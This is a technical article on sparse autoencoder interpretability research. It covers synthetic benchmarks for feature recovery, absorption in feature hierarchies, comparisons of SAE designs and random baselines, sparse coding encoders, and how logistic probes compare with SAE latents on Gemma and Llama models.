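Latent 1 in the example has exactly the right direction for "animal" but misses half of its firings. Latent 2 fires exactly when "dog" does, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the true "dog" direction. A 2026 workshop paper, *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, argues that, in general, recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering its firing pattern, or vice versa.

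The paper analyses the sparse reconstruction objective averaged over the whole data distribution, so the failures it describes don't depend on limited data or a poor optimiser. According to the paper, the objective alone can reward merging or splitting features. Absorption arises in sequence, because each direction the SAE selects changes the error left for later directions to fit. The encoder adds a separate limit, since a single ReLU can't always reproduce the ideal rule for when a latent should fire.

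The two kinds of recovery coincide only under certain conditions. One is that a single feature dominates the samples that matter for a latent. Another is that the learned directions form a regular simplex, meaning they are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. A feature hierarchy seems unlikely to meet the first condition, because a child feature never fires without its parent.

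On SynthSAEBench, the two kinds of recovery do not always improve together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the standard deviation of the feature strengths, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE design. They suggest that highly variable strengths make a feature's direction stand out, but also produce many weak firings that are hard to tell from interference. Chanin also found that MCC stays high as an SAE's L0 increases, while F1 declines past an optimum for most designs. The best SAE in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research* had an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.84. It would be an excellent detector, but using its decoder directions to add or remove a feature would change other features as well.

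### Scoring by tree level

None of these scores uses the feature hierarchy in its formula. Absorption affects them only indirectly, by lowering recall and making the directions less accurate.

Averaging over latents also hides failures near the top of the trees. The next table divides the 4,096 most frequent features by level, using the firing rates estimated earlier from the benchmark's settings:

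| Level | Features | Share of features | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 3% | 33% |
| Level 1 | 512 | 13% | 29% |
| Level 2 | 2,048 | 50% | 29% |
| Level 3 | 1,408 | 34% | 9% |

If an SAE had one latent for each of these features but absorption kept its 128 root latents from ever firing, mean F1 would fall by only 0.03, even though the roots account for a third of all firings. MCC would not fall at all if the directions were correct.

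The main published results do not separate scores by level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report averages over latents, including in their test with deeper trees. In the audit, Chanin divides test features into those inside and outside the top 4,096 and builds some tasks from groups of siblings, but does not report MCC or F1 for each level of the hierarchy.

A breakdown that would reveal absorption needs a parent's recall in two situations. Let $j$ be the latent matched to parent $P$:

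$$R_{\text{alone}} = \Pr(f_j > 0 \mid P \text{ fires, no child fires})$$

$$R_{\text{child}} = \Pr(f_j > 0 \mid P \text{ fires, a child fires})$$

The parent's ordinary recall is the average of $R_{\text{alone}}$ and $R_{\text{child}}$, weighted by how often each situation occurs. A latent that is simply a poor detector should have low values for both, whereas absorption gives a high $R_{\text{alone}}$ and a low $R_{\text{child}}$. For latent 1 in the example, $R_{\text{alone}}$ is 1 and $R_{\text{child}}$ is 0.25, a difference that can't be seen in the ordinary recall of 0.5. When recall is computed separately for each child, it is 1 with the bird and 0 with the dog, so the dog is the child involved in the absorption.

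Experimenters could also check whether the latents reproduce the tree by measuring how often each true parent's latent fires when its child's latent does. This is the activation coverage test that Cao and colleagues used to look for parents in GPT-2, applied to pairs whose relationship is already known. Coverage is always 1 between the true features but 0 between latents 1 and 2, so the SAE has turned a parent and child into two latents that never fire together.

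Both tests should start from each true feature and look for its latent, because starting from the latents would miss any parent the SAE failed to learn. They would also need more data than usual. The example in the benchmark's documentation evaluates an SAE on 500,000 samples, in which a typical level 1 feature fires about 7,000 times. Level 1 parents fire without a child at most about once in a thousand firings, so at most about seven of those samples could be used to estimate $R_{\text{alone}}$. Ten million samples would provide up to about 140, and the generator can produce them in about half a minute.

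Synthetic data also allows a more controlled test, in which the experimenter takes a sample where a parent and child both fire, subtracts the contributions of the child and its descendants from the activation, and runs the SAE again. If the parent's latent did not fire before the subtraction but fires after it, the child was suppressing it. The result is less certain for level 1 parents than for the most frequent roots. Those roots often fire alone, whereas for level 1 parents the SAE rarely saw samples like the edited one in training.

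## Training and comparing sparse autoencoder designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k under the same conditions. The design with the best reconstruction learned poor features, and a different design learned the best features despite reconstructing poorly.

### The training protocol

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a width of 4,096 latents and train each SAE on 200 million samples. Training takes about 195,000 updates with a batch size of 1,024, or 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor. In their comparison, they trained each design at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. For most designs, results varied too little between seeds for the spread to show on a plot.

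L0 has to match across designs because it affects every score. An SAE allowed to activate more latents can usually reconstruct more of the activation, but its latents also fire more often when their features are absent. Comparing one design at an L0 of 20 with another at 40 would mix the effect of L0 with the effect of the design.

BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs have a quota that sets L0 directly. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusts the sparsity penalty during training. After each batch, it multiplies the penalty by $1 + \Delta$ if the smoothed L0 $\bar\ell$ is above the target $\ell^*$, and by $1 - \Delta$ if it is below, where

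$$\Delta = 0.0003\, g \tanh\left(10\,\frac{|\bar\ell - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting. If L0 stays at 30 with a target of 25, the penalty doubles in about 2,400 batches, or just over 1% of training.

### Results by design

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, despite their poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between, with similar results on every score and nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs show the same contrast when trained on language models.

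The Matryoshka SAE's lead may be partly due to its settings. Its nested SAEs have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the benchmark has exactly 128 root features, which are also its most frequent. The innermost SAE therefore has one latent for each root, and its separate reconstruction loss rewards it for learning them. Every variant of the data on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared designs also has 128 roots. On a real model, nobody knows the right size for the innermost SAE, so the advantage could be smaller there.

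### Precision, recall and L0

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Counting firings explains much of this. The 4,096 most frequent features fire about 25 times per sample in total. If each latent tracks a different one of them, an SAE with an L0 of 15 must miss at least 10 of those 25 firings, and at least 20 of the firings of an SAE with an L0 of 45 must be false. These limits apply to totals over all firings, whereas the published precision and recall weight every latent equally.

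An L0 near 25 avoids both limits, but no design reached a near-perfect F1 even at that level. The remaining errors must come from the features and firing rules that the SAEs learned. Logistic probes trained with labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information for a higher F1 than the SAEs achieved.

### Dead latents

The Matryoshka SAE's scores dropped at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. They counted the latents that did not fire in a million samples. The number rose at an L0 of 15 for BatchTopK SAEs, and much more for Matryoshka SAEs. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but so rarely that the training procedure classed them as dead. This suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

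Both designs already used an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead latents. The standard version trains them to reconstruct what the live latents miss. In a Matryoshka SAE, this gives the wrong target to a dead latent among the first 128. The innermost SAE reconstructs the input without the other 3,968 latents, so its error is much larger than the full SAE's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed a separate auxiliary loss from each nested SAE's error. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the scores, especially at low L0, but some dead latents remained.

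Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents in these experiments. L1 SAEs had none either, as long as the penalty increased gradually over the first third of training.

### How Matching Pursuit works

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE, which Valérie Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, chooses them one at a time and has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, $r_0 = a$, and repeats two steps:

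$$l_t = \arg\max_l\; w_l \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}$$

In each round, the encoder finds the latent $l_t$ whose decoder direction $w_l$ has the largest dot product with the residual, then subtracts that latent's contribution from the residual. After $k$ rounds, the chosen latents form the reconstruction. If the encoder chooses the same latent twice, it adds the two values.

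In the first section's example of five directions spaced around a circle, Matching Pursuit avoids some false readings but can also select the wrong feature. When feature 1 fires at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The hand-built linear encoder gave false readings of 0.45 for the two neighbouring features, whereas Matching Pursuit selects feature 1 with a value of 2, leaving a residual of zero and no false readings. But when the two neighbours fire together at strength 1 and feature 1 is silent, the activation is (0.62, 0), and Matching Pursuit again selects feature 1, with a value of 0.62. The reconstruction is perfect and uses only one latent, even though the feature for that latent is inactive.

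Choosing the latent with the largest dot product also favours latents that mix parent and child features. Suppose "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions and fire at 6.0, 5.4 and 4.8 in one sample. The correct "animal" latent has a dot product of 6.0 with the activation, while a latent pointing along the sum of the three contributions has a dot product of 9.4. If the dictionary contains this mixed latent, the procedure chooses it first.

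### Varying the overlap between features

To test how overlap affects each design, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. They kept L0 at 25 and scaled the number of training samples by $(D/768)^{0.6}$, which gives about 100 million samples at 256 dimensions and 300 million at 1,536. The formula for random directions gives a mean largest overlap $\rho_{mm}$ of about 0.26 at 256 dimensions and 0.10 at 1,536.

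As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, for which it rose while MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits superposition noise, meaning that it improves its reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions, as in the example with the two neighbours. This differs from the usual sense of overfitting, which is memorising training samples, since the generator can supply unlimited new ones.

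A rough independent calculation supports this reading. If the 4,096 decoder directions were random and carried no information about the features, 25 rounds of Matching Pursuit would still capture more than half of a typical vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, about a quarter in 768 and about an eighth in 1,536. With fewer dimensions, it is easier to approximate any vector from a large set of directions, whatever they represent. A linear encoder benefits less because it often activates several overlapping latents that duplicate one another's contribution.

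### Varying the correlations, strengths and trees

Four further experiments, most with L0 fixed at 25, changed other properties of the data. In general, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best features and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

- **Correlation.** Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents. F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. Even the strongest setting produces only weak correlations between most features, so this says little about strongly correlated data. Changing the number of shared influences from 1 to 100 had almost no effect.
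- **Firing rate.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiplied all the firing probabilities by a common factor and scaled the SAEs' L0 to match. More frequent firing raised explained variance only for Matching Pursuit.
- **Spread of strengths.** They gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At high values explained variance fell along with F1, despite the rise in MCC already described.
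- **Depth.** With the deeper trees described earlier, the ranking was the same as on the standard benchmark. L1 SAEs did poorly on every score.

In the spread experiment, the L1 SAE unexpectedly had the best MCC of all five designs at high standard deviations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why. SAEs gain less from absorption when strengths vary more, so reduced absorption may explain part of the general rise in MCC. But this should help all the designs, so it doesn't explain the L1 SAE's lead. The top of the range is also extreme, because with means of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, and the generator sets them to zero.

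### A study in which most designs fail

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report much worse recovery in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per sample and no correlations or hierarchy. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and average sparsity. For each true feature, they measured the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction, using 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

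In one setting, where all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. These three designs still had an explained variance of about 0.67. In the other setting, where firing probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, explained variance was 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of which were among those that fired most often.

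An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but it is a weak result on this data. The following independent estimate shows how much a dictionary of random directions would explain if the $k$ best-matching latents fired on each sample, with values proportional to their dot products:

$$R^2 \approx \frac{s}{1 + s}, \qquad s = \frac{k\,m}{D}$$

Here $m$ is the average square of the $k$ largest of $L$ standard normal draws, where $L$ is the number of latents. For 20 latents out of 3,200, $m$ is about 8, so $s$ is 1.6 and $R^2$ is 0.62. The three failing designs thus barely improved on random directions. With 768 dimensions, 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, the same formula gives an $R^2$ of only 0.21. A given explained variance is therefore better evidence of learning on SynthSAEBench than on 100-dimensional data.

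Interference is also about twice as strong in this data. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, it is typically 0.44 times the strength of one firing, compared with 0.21 in SynthSAEBench-16k. Ignoring constant factors, Garg and colleagues' figure of $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions for nonlinear recovery comes to about 100 here, roughly the number available, and about 210 in SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 768.

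Korznikov and colleagues also count differently, giving every true feature the same weight, including those that fire a few times in a million samples. In the setting with unequal frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can recover 8% of the features and still capture much of the data. Under this count, an SAE with a perfect MCC on SynthSAEBench would score only 25%, because it has latents for a quarter of the features.

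### A conflict on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and the ranking differs from the original one:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
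| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Recovery here is each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, averaged over features. TopK scores much higher than the other designs, and Matryoshka scores lowest instead of highest. The Matryoshka result conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, but the TopK result does not, because they left plain TopK out of their main comparison.

The SAEs probably had a different width. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent has to cover four features on average, and a direction can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with each of four perpendicular features. An average over all features could therefore hardly exceed 0.5. TopK scored 0.64 and 0.83, so either the SAEs were wider or the average was over latents. Korznikov and colleagues also reused the hyperparameters from their 100-dimensional experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso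 tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and changed the Matryoshka auxiliary loss. The conflicting results show that a ranking of designs can depend on width and training settings even when the data is identical.

### Random baselines on real models

The other half of *Sanity Checks* asks whether the usual scores on real models can distinguish a trained SAE from one that is partly random. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

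- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder may move each direction only while its cosine similarity with the random starting point stays at 0.8 or higher.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 500 million training tokens and 32 latents per dimension. The table gives results for BatchTopK sparse autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

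| Version | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. In a separate test, a language model described each latent and then predicted when that latent would fire. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE's latents and 88% for the soft-frozen SAE's.

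Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but in their own significance tests the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probes and 20 of 30 for causal editing. These tests used only three seeds per SAE. The headline figures also take the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every score.

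The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it has learned, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. But 0.6 is far above the 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and it could be enough for many edits. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.69, probe accuracy to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68.

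The frozen decoder is a cleaner test of reconstruction. When its directions were spread evenly, it explained 0.43 of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma, 0.40 at layer 19, and 0.27 on Llama. The formula for random directions gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.30. Roughly half of the variance that the trained Gemma SAEs explain can therefore be explained without learning any directions.

Some of the scores seem uninformative. At one Llama layer, the causal editing test barely separated the fully trained SAE from a frozen baseline that explained none of the variance and had probe accuracy at chance. The baseline scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

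TopK's restricted versions also scored close to the trained TopK SAE on Gemma. This does not justify Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. If the scores cannot be used to tell whether an SAE has found the true features, they are not evidence that TopK failed to find them.

### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, argue that the encoder itself causes much of the trouble. A linear encoder has to produce the latents' values in one pass. Sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for every sample, looking for the non-negative values $f$ that minimise

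$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|a - W_{\text{dec}} f - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

ConSDL takes about 30 steps to find an approximate solution. The penalty shrinks every value, so ConSDL then keeps the chosen latents and refits their values without the penalty. Finally, it updates the decoder, using an extra loss that pushes similar directions apart when their latents fire on the same sample.

They tested the idea on data with 768 dimensions, between 3,072 and 12,288 features, and an average of 60 active features. The features fired independently, with frequencies ranging from equal to strongly unequal, which gave 16 settings in all. They scored directions by one-to-one matching, as MCC does, and also measured the correlation between true and estimated strengths. (They use the abbreviation MCC for this second score.)

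First they kept the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced only the encoder's output with optimised values. The results for equally frequent features show when this helps:

| Design | Features | Match of directions | Correlation of strengths, encoder | Correlation of strengths, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| L1 | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
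| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Given good directions, optimisation recovers strengths that the encoder missed, but it achieves almost nothing with bad directions. TopK's directions have a match of 0.18, hardly better than the 0.15 or so that random directions would get. When Choi and colleagues used sparse coding throughout training, ConSDL recovered both directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

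TopK's failure here is hard to square with its 99.9% recovery in *Sanity Checks*, where there were twice as many features per dimension. One likely reason is the amount of training. Choi and colleagues generated a million samples per setting and went through them five times, which is a fortieth of the SynthSAEBench budget. ConSDL's success shows that a million samples contain enough information to recover the features, but an ordinary SAE might also succeed with more training. The three studies differ in several other ways that affect recovery:

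| | SynthSAEBench-16k | *Sanity Checks* | *Beyond SAEs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 21 | 32 | 4 to 16 |
| Active features per sample | 34 | 20 | 60 |
| Typical interference, relative to one firing | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Latents per feature | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Hierarchy | yes | no | no |

### Whether a more expressive encoder helps

Matching Pursuit and ConSDL both replace the single linear pass with a search, but they get opposite results on synthetic data. This may be partly because Matching Pursuit never revises a choice. Once it has subtracted the wrong latent, later rounds can only compensate for the error. ConSDL adjusts all the values together, so it can lower a latent's value when others explain the activation better.

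The width of the dictionary probably matters too. Choi and colleagues gave their SAEs one latent for every feature, so the correct solution could explain the whole activation. On SynthSAEBench, about nine of the active features in a typical sample have no latent even in the best case. A search that keeps reducing the error will use the available latents to approximate the missing features. A linear encoder is less able to do this, which may help it on a narrow SAE.

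The evidence for searching is mixed on real models. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on two image models and two small language models and checked whether different random seeds led to the same result. Averaged over the four models, the directions of Matching Pursuit SAEs agreed across seeds almost as well as ConSDL's (0.82 and 0.84), but their latents' values agreed much less (0.49 and 0.78). About a quarter of the Matching Pursuit latents were dead or near-duplicates, which fits their low uniqueness on SynthSAEBench. In single-latent probes on 113 language tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Matching Pursuit scored lowest at 0.67, while the other designs scored 0.70 to 0.75. On images it was among the best. Matching Pursuit may have been at a disadvantage because its SAEs chose at most 32 latents per sample in training but about 128 in the tests.

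ConSDL's features agreed better between seeds, but its probe scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs, so it was not a better detector. It also took about ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE at the largest width. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, agreement does not prove that the features are correct, because every run could make the same mistake.

A hierarchy could cause that. ConSDL's sparsity penalty is lower when a child's latent absorbs its parent, as in an L1 SAE, and a more exact search may find the absorbed solution more reliably. The loss that separates similar directions would not prevent this, because it applies only to latents that fire on the same sample, and after full absorption the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child's fires. Training ConSDL on SynthSAEBench-16k, once with 4,096 latents and once with 16,384, would show how much of its success depends on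 the features being independent and how much on having a latent for each one.

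## Comparing logistic probes with sparse autoencoders

A logistic probe and an SAE latent both detect a feature with one set of weights and a cut-off, but only the probe learns its weights from labels. On synthetic data, probes show how well a linear detector can do with the right weights, so SAEs can be judged against them.

### The experiment on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 2 million activations from SynthSAEBench-16k and trained one probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The generator supplied the labels, about 8 billion of them. They held out 20% of the activations for testing and trained for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096, or about 26 passes through the remaining 1.6 million.

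Most features are rare, so a probe can achieve a low ordinary loss by nearly always predicting that its feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used a class-balanced loss, which gives extra weight to samples with the feature. If a feature fires on 1% of samples, each of those samples counts as much as 99 of the others. For each probe, they then tried 499 thresholds on 200,000 of the training activations and kept the one with the highest F1.

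| Score on the test activations | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| Accuracy | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
| Precision | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Recall | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| F1 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The best SAE in the same paper, a Matryoshka SAE, had a mean F1 of about 0.88. The probes' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only about 25 of the 4,096 features fire per sample on average, and probes that never fired would still have an average accuracy of 0.994.

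### Why AUC can be nearly perfect when F1 is not

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random sample with the feature gets a higher score from the probe than a random sample without it. Unlike F1, it does not depend on the threshold or on how rare the feature is.

If a feature fires on 1% of a million samples, 10,000 samples have the feature and 990,000 don't. A probe with an AUC of 0.9999 scores a sample with the feature below an average of 99 samples without it. To estimate F1, suppose that the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The two means are then 5.26 standard deviations apart. The table compares two thresholds for this probe.

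| Threshold | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two means | 9,960 | 4,230 | 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| 3.5 standard deviations above the lower mean | 9,610 | 230 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Under these assumptions, a class-balanced loss puts the default threshold at about the halfway point. That threshold gives a false alarm on 0.4% of the samples without the feature, but those samples are so numerous that false alarms make up 30% of all detections. Without tuning, this probe would have a lower F1 than the best SAE. The higher threshold gives an F1 close to the measured 0.974.

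### Whether the comparison is fair

In this example, changing the threshold moves F1 by 0.15, more than the difference of 0.09 between the probes and the best SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned every probe's threshold but counted an SAE latent as firing at any value above zero. Some of the difference may therefore come from the thresholds.

Tuning a latent's threshold could remove false firings but not recover missed ones, because the encoder has already set low values to zero. To do both, an experimenter would have to tune the threshold on the latent's values before the encoder sets the low ones to zero.

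The two averages also cover different features. The probe average includes each of the 4,096 most frequent features once, while the SAE average is taken over latents, so a feature without a latent does not lower it. To average both over the same features, one could use training samples to find the latent that best detects each of the 4,096 features, then score that latent on test samples.

The probes' largest advantage is their labels. For a feature that fires on 1% of samples, a probe has about 16,000 positive examples and no labelling errors. The SAEs train on about 125 times as many activations as the probes do, but without labels showing which features are present.

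A fairer comparison would go from a raw latent to a full probe in steps, adding one of the probe's advantages at a time to measure its effect. The table lists these steps, followed by a detector that uses the feature's true direction.

| Detector | What it gets from labels or ground truth | Result on SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|
| Raw latent, firing above zero | Nothing | F1 about 0.88 for the best SAE |
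| Latent with a tuned threshold | Threshold | Not measured |
| k-sparse probe | Choice of latents, their weights and the threshold | Balanced accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE at $k = 16$; F1 not measured |
| Full logistic probe | All weights and the threshold | F1 0.974 |
| True direction with a tuned threshold | True direction and threshold | Not measured; estimated F1 about 0.93 for a feature that fires on 1% of samples |

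The k-sparse result comes from Chanin, who tested on sets with equal numbers of samples with and without the feature. He points out that a k-sparse probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often does not lower the score. Balanced accuracy also hides errors that matter for rare features. A detector that is right on 99% of the samples with a feature and 99% of those without it has a balanced accuracy of 0.99, but if the feature fires on 1% of samples, half of the detections are false and the F1 is 0.66. The k-sparse figure therefore cannot be compared with the full probe's F1 of 0.974.

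The estimate for the true direction is an independent calculation. It assumes the detector takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, interference has a standard deviation of 1, and the feature's strength has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The best threshold gives an F1 of about 0.93 if the feature fires on 1% of samples and about 0.90 if it fires on 0.3%. Chanin's oracle SAE avoids this interference because it receives the exact feature strengths.

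The probes thus appear to do better than the true directions would, even though most of the features they are trained to detect fire on fewer than 1% of samples. A probe can do this by using information from other features. For example, if a frequent feature's direction overlaps with the target's, the probe can tilt its weights away from that direction and avoid many false positives.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the difference between probes and SAEs reflects a limitation of current SAE architectures. But an ordinary SAE encoder could use the probes' weights and thresholds, so its form does not rule out an F1 of 0.97. The SAE described in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reached that level. The main difficulty seems to be finding good weights without labels.

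### A good detector can have the wrong direction

A logistic probe is trained to separate samples with a feature from samples without it. The loss does not reward weights for pointing along the feature's true direction. In a hierarchy, the weights that best separate the samples often point in a different direction, because the presence of a child feature is evidence that its parent is present.

The following example is independent of the published work. Suppose "animal" fires on half of all samples and has four mutually exclusive children, one of which fires whenever "animal" does. The five directions are perpendicular, every firing has strength 3, and interference adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction. A probe could use the score

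$$x + w\,(y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4)$$

where $x$ is the activation's component along the "animal" direction, the $y_i$ are its components along the children's directions, and $w$ is the weight on each child. When "animal" fires, the mean score is $3(1 + w)$, and otherwise it is 0. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 4w^2}$. The separation between the two groups, in standard deviations, is therefore

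$$\frac{3(1 + w)}{\sqrt{1 + 4w^2}}$$

which is highest at $w = 1/4$. The table compares that probe with one that uses only the true direction. Each has its threshold halfway between the two means.

| | True direction ($w = 0$) | Best probe ($w = 1/4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| Error rate | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Cosine similarity with the "animal" direction | 1 | 0.89 |
| Misses if "animal" fires without a child | 6.7% | 16% |

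The probe's direction is slightly wrong, and this reduces its errors on data like its training data. It would do worse on a new kind of animal that activated none of the four children. With $m$ children instead of four, the best weight is $1/m$ and the cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/m}$. If a parent had only one child, and that child always fired with it, the probe would point halfway between the parent's direction and the child's.

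The wrong direction is also a problem for anyone who wants to change a network's activations, because adding the best probe's direction to an activation would add "animal" along with a small amount of each of its child features.

The same incentive exists in SynthSAEBench-16k, where roots fire with a child about 89% of the time and level 1 parents almost always do. A child's probe can also put positive weight on the parent and negative weight on the siblings, which never fire alongside the child. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report only detection scores for their probes, so the size of these effects on the benchmark is unknown. They could measure it with the cosine similarity between each probe's weights and its feature's direction.

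### Probes and SAEs on language models

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help build better classifiers on real models. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a historical figure was a politician, or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". They trained classifiers on each text's last-token activation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

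Each SAE classifier was a k-sparse probe, a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the task's two classes. The probes used public JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents for Gemma, and public TopK SAEs for Llama.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. A researcher would normally try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this choice with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the AUC on separate test data. This test, which they call a "quiver of arrows", measures what SAE probes add to the other methods.

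| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Selected for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
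| Changed inputs | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation data is unreliable in the last two conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression there. Having more probes to choose from increases the chance of selecting one that did well on validation data by luck, but direct comparisons in the other conditions also favoured the ordinary methods.

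An SAE calculates its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They could help only by making a concept easier to learn, especially from a few examples. A rough independent estimate suggests that true features would help a great deal. With five positive and five negative examples of a SynthSAEBench feature that belongs to no tree, that feature would almost certainly be the only one active in all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A classifier based on the difference between the two groups' average activations would have an AUC of only about 0.8, because ten samples are too few to average out the interference. The lack of any benefit on language models therefore suggests that the SAEs' latents did not match the concepts in the tasks well. This could be a fault of the SAEs, or the tasks could test concepts that the models do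 not represent as single features. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, suggest that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

One of the tasks with changed inputs shows that a latent can match a concept too narrowly. On English text, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent did not fire on the French phrase.

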